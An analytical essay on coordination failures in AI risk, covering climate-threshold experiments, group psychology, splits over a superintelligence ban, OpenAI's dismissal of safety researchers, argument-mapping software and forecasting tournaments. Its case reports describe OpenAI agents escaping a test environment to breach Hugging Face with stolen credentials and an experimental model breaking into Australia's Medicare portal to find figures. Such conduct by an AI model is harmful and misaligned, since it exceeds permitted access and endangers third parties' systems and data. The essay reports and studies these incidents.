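People who fully understand each other and want the same outcome can still fail to act together because they don't know where the danger begins. *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) showed this with a game about climate change.

Participants played in groups of ten. Each could contribute up to 20 chips to a common pool. Ten of the chips cost €0.10 each and the other ten cost €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the total fell short of a threshold, every member lost €15. Players could propose a group target and pledge a contribution before deciding how much to contribute, but the pledges were not binding.

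In some groups, everyone knew that the threshold was 150 chips. In others, members knew only that it was between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely. Groups with a known threshold usually avoided the loss. When the threshold was uncertain, cooperation collapsed and the loss became almost inevitable. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference.

The payoffs explain why. If the threshold is 150 and the group has 149 chips, the next chip costs the giver at most €1 and saves them €15. If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, one more chip reduces the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to the giver, who also gets the usual €0.05, so an expensive chip costs €1 and returns €0.20. The same chip is worth €2 to the whole group. Uncertainty therefore turns a game like the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, in which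 everyone would be better off if they all gave more, but each player does better by holding back.

A narrower range can reverse this. If the range is $W$ chips wide, an expensive chip is worth giving when

$$\frac{15}{W} + 0.05 > 1,$$

which means that $W$ must be less than about 16. In *Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width of the range and found a dividing line of this kind. Groups on the narrow side often avoided the disaster, while groups on the wide side almost always failed. Research that reduces uncertainty may therefore do nothing for cooperation until it has reduced it enough. With these payoffs, narrowing the range from 100 chips to 30 would not be enough.

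The experiments are relevant to AI because the players failed even though they all knew the rules, the odds and the stakes. If AI companies are in the same position, a shared, perfect model of the uncertainty would not be enough to make them hold back. They would need a way to hold each other to their commitments, or much better knowledge of where the danger lies.

But the comparison is loose. The players could not punish anyone who broke a pledge, whereas companies and governments deal with each other repeatedly and can impose penalties. The players also had equal stakes, while an AI company may profit greatly from going further than its rivals. Above all, the players knew that a threshold existed and had the same information about where it might be. People in AI disagree about whether there is a threshold, and some expect harm to build up gradually. Someone who thinks there is no threshold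 has no reason to contribute, so an apparent failure to coordinate may partly be a difference in beliefs.

The results also suggest a use for the capability thresholds in laws and company policies. Nobody knows at what level of ability an AI model would cause a disaster, but a government can choose a test result and penalise any company that releases a model above it without stronger safeguards. Companies would then know the threshold and the penalty for ignoring it. A threshold that a company sets for itself and can change at any time is much less likely to have this effect.

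### Group loyalty and group discussion

Field's survey gives only limited support to the idea that loyalty to a camp determines people's opinions about AI. Loyal members would probably adopt their camp's whole set of beliefs, including logically unrelated ones, but the beliefs that clustered together in the survey mostly have a logical connection. For instance, someone who thinks AI will remain a tool without goals of its own has good reason to think people can switch it off. The question of whether some AI systems might deserve moral consideration is less related to the other beliefs, and answers to it correlated little with them. However, loyalty may matter less in a confidential survey than in front of colleagues or funders.

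Psychologists have studied groups and rivalries much more thoroughly outside AI than within it. None of the following results come from AI organisations, so they are only a guide to what might happen there.

Groups tend to discuss what their members all already know. *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies of this tendency. In a typical study, a group has to choose the best of several options, such as job candidates, but each member sees only some of the facts that favour the best one. The group can identify it only if members share what they alone know. Groups mentioned far more of the information everyone had than of the information only one person had. They were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members had all the facts from the start.

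A meeting between AI safety engineers and regulators could go wrong in the same way. Suppose an engineer knows that a safeguard often fails on tasks lasting several hours, and an official knows that a new rule will allow companies to use AI for such tasks. Only someone who knows both facts would easily see the danger, but the two might spend the whole meeting discussing risks they have both read about. It could help if everyone wrote down what they think the others don't know before the discussion starts. Experts in real meetings have more time than participants in these experiments and can consult documents, but they may also use different vocabularies, which makes information harder to share.

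Opponents also tend to overestimate each other's hostility. In *Exaggerated Meta-Perceptions Predict Intergroup Hostility between American Political Partisans*, Moore-Berg and colleagues (2020) asked Democrats and Republicans how they saw the other party and how they thought the other party saw them. Each side thought the other's prejudice against it was about twice as strong as the other reported. Ruggeri and colleagues (2021) found similar misperceptions among 10,207 people in 26 countries in *The General Fault in Our Fault Lines*. Telling people what the other side really thought made them less likely to assume it had bad motives.

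The AI safety and AI ethics communities are much smaller than political parties, and many researchers publish on both subjects, so their members may know each other better than members of opposing parties do. Researchers could check this with an inexpensive survey of how worried members of each community are about a list of harms, and how worried they think members of the other community are. If safety researchers care more about discrimination than ethics researchers expect, or ethics researchers care more about catastrophe than safety researchers expect, publishing the results might make cooperation easier. If the predictions are accurate, better communication is less likely to bring the communities together, because they already understand each other's priorities.

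## What case reports show

Between 2023 and 2026, safety advocates, AI companies, an outside evaluator and the Australian government all had trouble acting together, for quite different reasons. They had much more to lose than people who take part in surveys and experiments, who have little at stake.

### The 2023 statement on extinction risk

Many people working on AI risk have agreed publicly at least once. On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it, although their companies compete for the same staff and customers, and so did many people who wanted those companies to slow down or stop.

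On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute released a more demanding statement. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks, until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can build it safely and strong public support for building it. The institute's president, Tegmark (2025), writes in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* that he offered the statement to the chief executives of all the leading US AI companies and none signed. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, signed both statements.

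An executive could sign the 2023 statement without changing any of the company's plans, whereas signing the 2025 statement would have meant calling for a ban on something the company was trying to build. In Keohane's terms, the 2023 agreement was closer to harmony than to cooperation, because nobody had to adjust their plans to suit anyone else.

The division over what to do predated the 2023 statement on extinction, so the two statements don't show that a united movement later split. In March 2023, two months before that statement, the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking AI developers to pause training of their most powerful models for six months. None of the three executives signed that letter either. The statement on extinction succeeded because it left out the question of what to do.

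### The split over a halt to superintelligence

Tegmark divides people who identify with AI safety into two camps. The racing camp thinks superintelligence is inevitable because of market competition, weak regulation or China, so it is better for their own company or country to build it first. The halting camp thinks racing is bad because superintelligence might be uncontrollable, take power away from people or kill them all. He says the racing camp tends to prefer voluntary commitments, while the halting camp wants binding standards like those for medicines.

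The camps may have split because they have different principles. A commenter on Tegmark's post welcomed the 2025 statement for breaking up an alliance between people who want to prevent superintelligence and people who don't, because the two groups "are trying to do very different things". If the commenter is right, the groups were mistaken in thinking they shared a cause, and correcting that mistake made joint action less likely.

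Another explanation is money, since employees and grantees of AI companies have an obvious reason not to call for a ban on the companies' main project. But Tegmark thinks it is too simple to say that company funding predicts which camp someone joins. He mentions an employee of a leading company who said he would sign if he weren't afraid it would hurt his career.

Some people also objected to the wording. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, replied to the post that the statement was vague and hard to put into practice because there is no agreed definition of superintelligence or of what counts as working on it. He also expected a prohibition to drive development into secrecy, which he thinks would be terrible for safety. Tegmark had left the terms loose on purpose, arguing that experts and legislators can work out the details once there is political will for a ban. This is the strategic ambiguity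 Eisenberg described, but it put off some of the people it was supposed to attract. Another commenter pointed out that the statement does not mention laws, and that scientists and engineers have often kept to voluntary limits, such as the guidelines against contaminating other planets.

Whether the split is a coordination failure depends on why each member of the racing camp wants to race. Some would gladly stop if they were sure every other company and country would too. They and the halting camp both prefer a global halt to a race, but they lack a way to trust or verify other developers. One commenter took roughly this view, writing that people should try for global coordination while preparing for a rushed world, and that a relatively responsible developer should not stop alone. Someone who believes this could consistently sign the 2025 statement, because it proposes a ban for everyone.

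Others in the racing camp would not want even a universal halt, because they expect superintelligence to do more good than harm, and people like Barak expect the ban itself to do damage. They honestly disagree with the halting camp, and better communication would probably clarify their disagreements without narrowing them. Nobody has counted how many people hold each view.

Employees who agree with the statement but are afraid to sign it face a smaller and much clearer coordination problem. Tegmark invited them to write to him privately and promise to sign if a certain number of their colleagues did. Suppose 60 employees of one company agree with the statement. Twenty would sign if at least 10 colleagues did, another 20 would want at least 25, and the last 20 would want at least 60. Until someone signs, no one has a reason to go first. One trusted person collecting all the promises would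 be enough to change this, because they could see that the first 40 can sign together, each alongside 39 colleagues. All 40 would prefer that to silence, so their silence would be a coordination failure in the economists' strict sense.

Nobody knows how many such employees there are, and having many co-signers may not be enough to reassure them. Barak encouraged any colleague who wanted to sign to do so, and said that as far as he knew, nobody at OpenAI had suffered for supporting SB 1047, a proposed California law on AI safety. Other commenters replied that nobody could promise protection from future managers or employers, and he agreed.

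Several readers objected to the post's title, which asks people to pick a side. They worried that it would turn a range of opinions into two hostile groups, as happened with climate change in the United States, and that people who felt insulted would become more fixed in their views. One replied that most other countries had not polarised similarly over climate change and that the effect of polarisation on climate policy was unclear. The surveys of political partisans suggest that the worry is reasonable, since members of opposing groups tend to overestimate each other's hostility. But the worry is a stronger objection to asking people to pick a side than to describing the disagreement.

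### The case for a more varied movement

Those readers wanted less division, but Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks safety organisations are too alike. In *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch*, he argues that they resemble each other more than they resemble anyone else, so outsiders treat them as a single movement and blame all of them for one group's mistakes. His main example is SB 1047, a bill that some groups campaigned hard for. California's governor vetoed it in 2024, and the backlash hit most safety organisations.

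A shared reputation is dangerous for the same reason as the unilateralist's curse. If ten groups each try something bold with a 10% chance of going badly wrong, and outsiders judge them together, there is a 65% chance that at least one attempt goes badly wrong and all ten groups suffer. Each group therefore has a reason to restrain the others, and promising but risky ideas go untried.

Leicht wants groups to be different enough that they don't have to restrain each other. For example, one group might ally with workers who fear losing their jobs to AI, while another advises national security officials. A single organisation would find it hard to do both, because the labour campaign could make the officials suspicious. He also thinks groups should separate work they now often combine, such as presenting neutral expert opinion and lobbying for particular laws, because opponents use the lobbying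 to portray the experts as biased. He wants the differences to be genuine, and thinks public disagreement between safety groups is one of the few ways to gain credibility.

He attributes the similarity to the movement's early success. A few funders, mainly Open Philanthropy and for a time the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, decided which organisations to support. Staff came through a few training routes, and new organisations copied whatever had worked elsewhere. This resembles the model in which every researcher chooses the most promising method. The similarity could be a coordination failure, because each group may be sensible to copy a design that funders like even if all of them would be safer with more varied designs.

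Leicht's evidence is mostly his own observation of the field, and he doesn't measure how similar the organisations are. Opponents would also have a reason to lump safety groups together however much the groups differed. Leicht accepts that some unfair attacks are unavoidable but thinks groups can give opponents fewer grounds for attack. A more serious problem is that members of a varied movement might undermine each other's efforts, for instance if those on the left and right backed incompatible bills.

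Tegmark's account of two camps and Leicht's account of a uniform movement are compatible, because Tegmark describes goals and Leicht describes methods and public image. People can disagree deeply about whether anyone should build superintelligence while working for organisations that look the same to a senator. A more varied movement could still act together on particular rules. Tegmark associates support for binding standards with the halting camp, but OpenAI and Anthropic both told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October 2026 that they would welcome mandatory reporting of AI incidents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

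### OpenAI, METR and the three dismissals

The dispute between OpenAI and three of its safety researchers began with an investigation the company had requested. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in the evaluator METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Up to this point the two organizations were cooperating, and METR had an official role inside the company.

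By 2 October, OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) described reports that some material might have gone to an outside AI safety organisation. The three then published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, and the company responded publicly on 9 October.

ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives two conflicting accounts of why OpenAI dismissed the researchers. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and called this a breach of trust. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but gave few details. Korbak said the company had told him it fired him for how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his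 job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to preserve people's ability to monitor AI models, and according to the letter he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

Both sides say they want safe models. OpenAI also wants to control its confidential information, as companies normally do. This can matter for safety too, because details of how a company monitors its models could help someone evade the monitoring. The researchers wanted OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company, and they feared that its messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from speaking openly.

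At least three explanations fit these facts. The researchers may have knowingly broken a clear rule, in which case OpenAI enforced its policy and the parties wanted different things. OpenAI may instead have used the policy as a pretext to remove people whose work was inconvenient, which would also be a conflict of aims, though a much more troubling one. Or the company may have told its staff to help METR without making clear what they could share and how. This would be a coordination failure, because both sides would have been better off with a written agreement at the start.

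Korbak's account fits the third explanation fairly well, since he says the company objected to the manner of communication and never told him more. But in disputes like this, the accused person often says the rule was unclear and the company often says it was clear. The policy, the messages to METR, and whatever agreement set out METR's access would help to settle the matter. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether there was an alternative both sides would have preferred, so the charge of a coordination failure remains unproven.

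The dismissals could still damage communication, whichever side is right. Suppose an employee thinks passing a certain detail to an evaluator would do some good, and values that good at 1 and keeping the job at 50. The employee will share the detail only if the risk of dismissal is below 2%. If colleagues have just lost their jobs for reasons nobody fully understands, and the employee now puts the risk at 5%, the employee won't share it, even though there is a 95% chance that doing so would cause no trouble. This also hurts OpenAI, because outsiders will trust an evaluation less if they suspect that staff were afraid to talk.

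A list of what employees may tell an evaluator, with a named person to decide unclear cases, would be an easy way to reduce that fear. It would not help if OpenAI wanted to keep embarrassing findings from its evaluator. OpenAI's willingness to publish such a list would therefore be modest evidence about which explanation is right.

### The Medicare breach

The third episode is the best documented, because the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. In June 2026, OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. It gave the model a research question about government spending on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. When the model had trouble finding the figures, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, to look for them. OpenAI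 found no evidence that the model had seen anyone's medical records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out who knew what and when:

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal, run by the agency Services Australia | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public | 83 |
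| 11 September | Agency staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the incident | 92 |

The delay had three parts with different causes. During the first, which lasted up to 54 days, apparently nobody knew about the breach. OpenAI found it only because the Hugging Face incident had prompted the company to review billions of earlier training and testing runs. This part of the delay was a monitoring failure, and better coordination with Australia would not have shortened it.

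OpenAI knew about the breaches for 29 days before it told the Australian government. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told the parliamentary inquiry that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that it had since learned it is better to send even partial information. The account it gave after the delay was still incomplete. The September email said there was no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the company later found the model had retrieved credentials, among other things.

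Workload may also have played a part. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents with its agents, and in the autumn it was spending over $500,000 a day on the review, according to Information Age's report from the inquiry. But workload explains the time OpenAI took to find the breach better than it explains the month's delay after the company had recorded it. OpenAI may have been putting off an embarrassment, though Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email, and a company that cared only about its reputation might have sent nothing.

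The last nine days of the delay occurred within the Australian government. OpenAI had emailed a report of a "security vulnerability" to an inbox for the public, and the agency's staff handled it like other reports of that kind, first checking whether the flaw was real. The email did explain what the model had done, which was more serious than a website flaw because an AI company's agent had broken into a government system. *Rapid review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, found that the government had good procedures for malicious attacks but that they were not designed to identify incidents like this one. Officials were unsure how new this kind of incident was, so they did not consider the wider consequences early. The review also called the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate.

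So a channel existed, but it was poorly suited to this purpose. Australia seems to have had no AI-specific reporting duty, since the review recommends that the government consider creating one. It is less clear whether an older law required OpenAI to report the breach. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese did not directly answer when journalists asked whether the company had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law. The reporting laws in the EU and the American states would not have helped, because reports under those laws go to those governments' own offices.

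Of the three disputes, this one comes closest to meeting the test for a coordination failure. An email or phone call in mid-August would have taken OpenAI almost no effort and would have let Services Australia secure the portal a month sooner. Both parties now say they would have preferred that. In its apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI admits that it should have handled its response better.

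OpenAI said this after the story had become public, which makes it weaker evidence. In August it may have preferred to wait, hoping the matter would prove trivial. If so, the two sides had conflicting aims, and a better contact list alone would not have brought the news sooner. The nine days inside the government are a clearer case of coordination failure, because it is hard to see which agency gained from the others not knowing.

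Australia's plans address both possibilities. The government has accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, which include closer contact with AI companies and possible staff exchanges. It also wants a regulator that can penalise companies for failing to report cyber incidents "rapidly". There is no deadline yet, and EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the published review creates no new duty.

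The penalties need to be set carefully because the government often depends on the company to reveal the incident. Suppose reporting a breach costs a company $10 million in fines and lost business, and a concealed breach has a 5% chance of being discovered. Concealment is then cheaper on average unless being caught would cost more than $200 million. The review also suggests a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm. If the government prosecuted companies for breaches they had promptly reported, companies might report fewer of them. The government could avoid this by penalising late reports heavily and treating early ones leniently.

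### How much a few cases can show

Journalists and parliaments investigate public failures. OpenAI notified more than 100 organisations about its agents, and the Australian case is well known because it involved a government, health data and an angry prime minister. The Medicare delay was an exception if most of the other notifications arrived within days, but if they all took a month, OpenAI had a general problem with disclosure. The company could show which is true by publishing the dates when it learned of each incident and told the affected organisation.

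Openness also affects which companies appear in case reports. Two of these disputes centre on OpenAI, partly because it disclosed incidents that outsiders might have missed. Information Age mentions that Anthropic's agents have also broken into other organisations' websites. A company that looked less carefully for incidents, or disclosed fewer of them, would seem to have a better record.

No one can observe what would have happened with better coordination. An email to Services Australia in August might have waited in the same inbox and taken the same nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office. Clearer rules for talking to METR might have led OpenAI to share less with it. Safety advocates might have written a statement in 2025 that the chief executives would sign, but only by leaving out the ban.

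## Trials of argument maps and structured debate about AI risk

Researchers can test tools meant to help people with different views on AI risk reason together, although they can't rerun the Medicare breach to see whether better communication would have changed the outcome. They have published measurements for two kinds of tool, argument maps and structured debates. An argument map shows the claims behind a conclusion and how they depend on each other. In a structured debate, opponents follow rules that make them explain each other's views and look for evidence that would change their minds.

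### Maps drawn by hand

In 2019 Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah drew a diagram of the main disputed hypotheses about AI risk. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR), a team of more than a dozen people, greatly expanded the diagram and began publishing the result in 2021. The expanded map includes how fast computer hardware will improve, how suddenly AI might become far more capable, whether particular kinds of safety research would work, and how a catastrophe might happen.

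The links show which disputes affect others. For example, people disagree about whether advanced AI will act as an agent with goals. If it does, it is more likely to try to modify itself or design a successor. That could make a very rapid rise in ability more likely, which could in turn make a catastrophe more likely. Someone who doubts the first step can see which later worries that doubt affects.

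The team also planned to ask experts for probabilities and calculate the chance of each kind of catastrophe, but had done little of this as of 2021. It asked readers to point out errors and missing disputes, which could improve the map but would not show whether the map helped anyone work together. Editing the full map required an expensive software licence, a considerable drawback for a map that many groups were supposed to share.

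### Maps made by software

Meyer, whose thesis diagnosed a coordination crisis, designed a system called AMTAIR (Automating Transformative AI Risk Modeling) to make such maps much faster. A language model first picks out the claims in a text and records which depend on which, in a format called ArgDown. It then adds probabilities, in an extension called BayesDown. The software turns the result into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each claim has a table of how probable it is given the claims it directly depends on. A user can change an input to represent a policy and see how the other probabilities change. Meyer reports that the system extracted Joe Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI in minutes, a job that would take weeks by hand.

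A small example shows what such a network can do. Suppose a report argues that racing leads AI companies to skip safety tests, and that skipping tests makes a disaster more likely. The network has three claims in a row: companies race, companies skip tests, and a disaster happens. Ana and Ben both accept this structure and differ on one number:

| Probability that... | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| companies race | 80% | 80% |
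| they skip tests, if they race | 60% | 60% |
| they skip tests, if they do not race | 10% | 10% |
| a disaster happens, if they skip tests | 30% | 5% |
| a disaster happens, if they test | 2% | 2% |

Both put the chance that companies skip tests at

$$0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.5.$$

Ana therefore puts the chance of disaster at $0.5 \times 0.30 + 0.5 \times 0.02 = 16\%$, and Ben puts it at $0.5 \times 0.05 + 0.5 \times 0.02 = 3.5\%$. If a new law reduced the chance of skipped tests to 10%, Ana's estimate would fall to 4.8% and Ben's to 2.3%.

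The network shows that Ana and Ben disagree only about what happens when companies skip tests. Even if both became certain that companies are racing, Ana's estimate would be 18.8% and Ben's would be 3.8%. A study of what goes wrong with poorly tested models would be much more useful to them than a debate about how hard companies are racing.

The calculation for the law works only if the links represent causes. In MTAIR's map, a link means only that information about one claim should affect the estimate of another. A ringing fire alarm, for example, is evidence of fire, but removing alarms would not prevent fires. AMTAIR searches the text for causal claims, so its networks suit policy questions better if those claims are correct.

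### How well the software reads an argument

Checking an extracted map is difficult because there may be no single correct one. *The Validation Frontier*, an appendix to Meyer's thesis, describes two experts mapping the same two sentences about AI that seeks resources and tries to preserve itself. One draws a single chain from advanced AI through unaligned goals to catastrophe. The other treats resource-seeking, self-preservation and a lack of alignment as separate causes. Both readings are reasonable, but only the second map has an obvious place to add a policy that improves alignment.

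The appendix reports a structural F1 score of about 0.75 to 0.80 for well-structured arguments. The score combines precision, the share of the software's output that matches the reference map, with recall, the share of the reference map that the software finds:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

Suppose a person finds 20 links in a text and the software finds 18, of which 15 match. The software has missed five of the person's links and added three that the person did not draw, so its precision is 83%, its recall is 75% and its F1 is 0.79. AMTAIR did about 20% worse on informal blog posts than on academic papers, which is a problem because people in the field do much of their arguing on forums. It did worst on arguments that leave important steps unstated.

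Johannes and Jelena Meyer also mapped the same texts independently. They agreed on roughly 85% of the main causal relations and about 70% of the individual claims, and their probability estimates correlated at about 0.6. Both share the thesis author's surname, and the appendix doesn't state their expertise or the number of texts, so these figures are only a rough guide to how much two experts would agree.

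The software's F1 score looks respectable, given that two people do not agree completely. The disagreement over probabilities is more worrying, because the numbers in a network may depend a lot on who read the text. A correlation can also understate disagreement, since it would be a perfect 1 even if one reader always gave twice the probability the other did.

The software's own probabilities were within 0.15 of expert estimates in 70% of cases. Errors of this size could still reverse the result in the example above. If the software read Ben's 5% as 20% and Ana's 30% as 15%, Ben's chance of disaster would be 11% and Ana's 8.5%, so the network would show the wrong person as more worried. Meyer recommends that people review the numbers, and the appendix reports that even a little review helps enormously.

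All these results measure how closely an extracted map matches its text, and a map could match perfectly without changing what any organisation does. The appendix leaves user studies to future work. It also raises the question of whether different extractions of one text lead to similar policy conclusions, but reports no answer. In *Toward Coordinated AI Governance*, Meyer lists agreement between experts' underlying structures among his empirical findings, but he supports this by saying that "theoretical analysis suggests" formal comparison would reveal it. The structure Ana and Ben share is therefore an assumption, and real opponents might not share one.

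### Eight weeks of structured debate

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute tested structured debate among people who disagreed by running a tournament on threats to humanity. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting events, gave 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much. Critics suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments for AI risk before.

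The institute tested this explanation in April and May 2023 with a smaller, more intensive project, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The 22 participants discussed AI risk on an online forum and in one-on-one calls every two weeks. The institute's staff moderated about 35 of the calls and asked participants to summarise each other's views.

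The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse that kept either the human population below a million or the world economy tiny for at least a million years.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 11, including nine superforecasters | 11 AI safety and generalist researchers |
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
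| Median risk at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median risk at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Raised their forecast | 5, plus 1 who corrected a typo | 0 |
| Lowered their forecast | 4 | 6 |

The gap between the medians shrank by about a fifth, but the debate probably caused only part of this. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians and the public were paying much more attention to AI. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because of the policy response.

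A control group would have helped separate the effects of the debate from those of the news. The institute could have asked similar people for forecasts at the start and end without having them debate. If the median forecast of the concerned people in that group had also fallen from 25% to 20%, the debate would have had no visible effect on the median. Rosenberg and colleagues describe no such group. The journal *Risk Analysis* published a version of the study in 2025.

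Recruitment also limits what the results show. The institute chose sceptics from its tournament who had given less than a 1% chance of extinction and had explained their reasoning well. For the concerned group, it began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, then searched more widely for AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI. It wanted participants who would collaborate, so people in an ordinary dispute might do worse. With only 11 people on each side, a median could also shift noticeably if one or two changed their minds.

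The project gave the sceptics extra reading on the case for AI risk and three sessions with experts on the subject. The concerned group received no equivalent reading or sessions on the case for scepticism. Any bias this introduced probably made the sceptics more likely to become worried, so it is striking that their views hardly changed.

Opponents in other fields do not often abandon their positions either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations, found that about 34% reported a change in belief, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. Many of these scholars had run experiments together, whereas the AI participants were arguing about the rest of the century and could not run an experiment to settle their disagreement.

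### Understanding without persuasion

At the end, participants listed the best arguments on both sides, and the two groups' lists mostly matched. For instance, the concerned group knew that the sceptics thought extinction would require many unlikely steps, and the sceptics knew that the concerned group thought nobody had solved AI alignment. This is fairly good evidence that misunderstanding was not the main cause of the disagreement, at least among these people.

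The match was not complete, though. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project noticed that the sceptics' version of the concerned case left out its first argument, that humanity will survive only if many things go right. The concerned group's version of the sceptical case had no heading for the argument that 2100 is too soon for AI to become dangerous enough. The institute judged the match itself and did not ask participants during the project whether their opponents had understood them.

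The missing argument about timing was important. Both groups thought AI would probably surpass people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. The median probability was 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the concerned group. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that one of a wider set of terrible outcomes would happen in the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%.

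Much of the dispute was about when AI would become dangerous rather than whether it would, which the forecasts for 2100 alone don't show. This is useful to know, even though neither side changed its mind, because a sceptic who expects four more centuries of human control has good reason to support slow, patient research but much less reason to support an emergency pause.

### Looking for cruxes

The project also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change people's views on the larger dispute. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas, and participants made forecasts on 33 of the best. One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off in the real world.

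Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its value with two participants under the aliases Blake and Yael:

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the evaluator finds these abilities | 15% | 31.5% |
| Risk of catastrophe, at present | 0.20% | 22.9% |
| Risk, if the evaluator finds them | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Risk, if it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% |

Yael and Blake start 22.7 percentage points apart. A positive finding would widen the gap to about 30.3 points, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly would. A negative finding would narrow it to 19.2 points. With a compromise probability of 22% for a positive finding, these rounded figures give an expected gap of about 21.6 points. The study's figure is 21.5, about 5% less than the original gap.

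Even that reduction depends on using the compromise probability. Using Yael's probability of 31.5%, the expected gap remains 22.7 points, because a reasonable person can't expect new evidence to move them in a particular direction on average. Using Blake's, it falls to 20.9. On this measure, a question narrows the expected gap between two such people only if they disagree about its likely answer, so that one of them will probably be surprised. The best cruxes are therefore questions whose answers the two sides predict differently and can check soon.

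However, debating a prediction on which two sides disagree may not bring them closer on the main question. The median concerned participant gave an 80% chance that the US government would, by 2030, require AI systems to be tested before deployment, and the median sceptic gave 10%. Yet neither would have changed their estimate of the risk of catastrophe, whether or not this happened.

Each group would also be influenced most by changes of opinion on its own side. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 6%, but the median sceptic's would not change. If the median superforecaster's estimate of extinction rose to at least 5%, the median sceptic's estimate of catastrophe would rise to 1%. Group loyalty could explain this, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that people expect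 those whose reasoning they trust to respond only to good evidence. In either case, a map or report may be more persuasive from a trusted colleague than from an opponent.

### How the forecasts have fared

Most of the 2023 questions will not resolve until 2030, so the best evidence so far comes from the 2022 tournament. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, so their records give little general reason to trust one group over the other.

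Both groups did less well on AI, underestimating its progress, especially the superforecasters, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The reference site Longterm Wiki reports that superforecasters had given the AI progress that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. In 2022 the superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts in 2030. AI models reached the gold-medal standard in 2025.

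This weakens the sceptics' argument that dangerous AI is a long way off. It is less relevant to whether an advanced AI would want to harm people or could kill everyone, which the two groups also disputed. Most of the concerned group in 2023 were not among the tournament's experts, so the experts' better record on AI is not the group's own.

The 2023 participants underestimated AI too. The median concerned participant gave a 10% chance, and the median sceptic 20%, that AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030. AI has since solved long-standing open problems in mathematics. But participants had said in advance that this would barely change their estimates of AI risk. The median would be 20% among concerned participants and 0.12% among sceptics, the same as at the end of the project.

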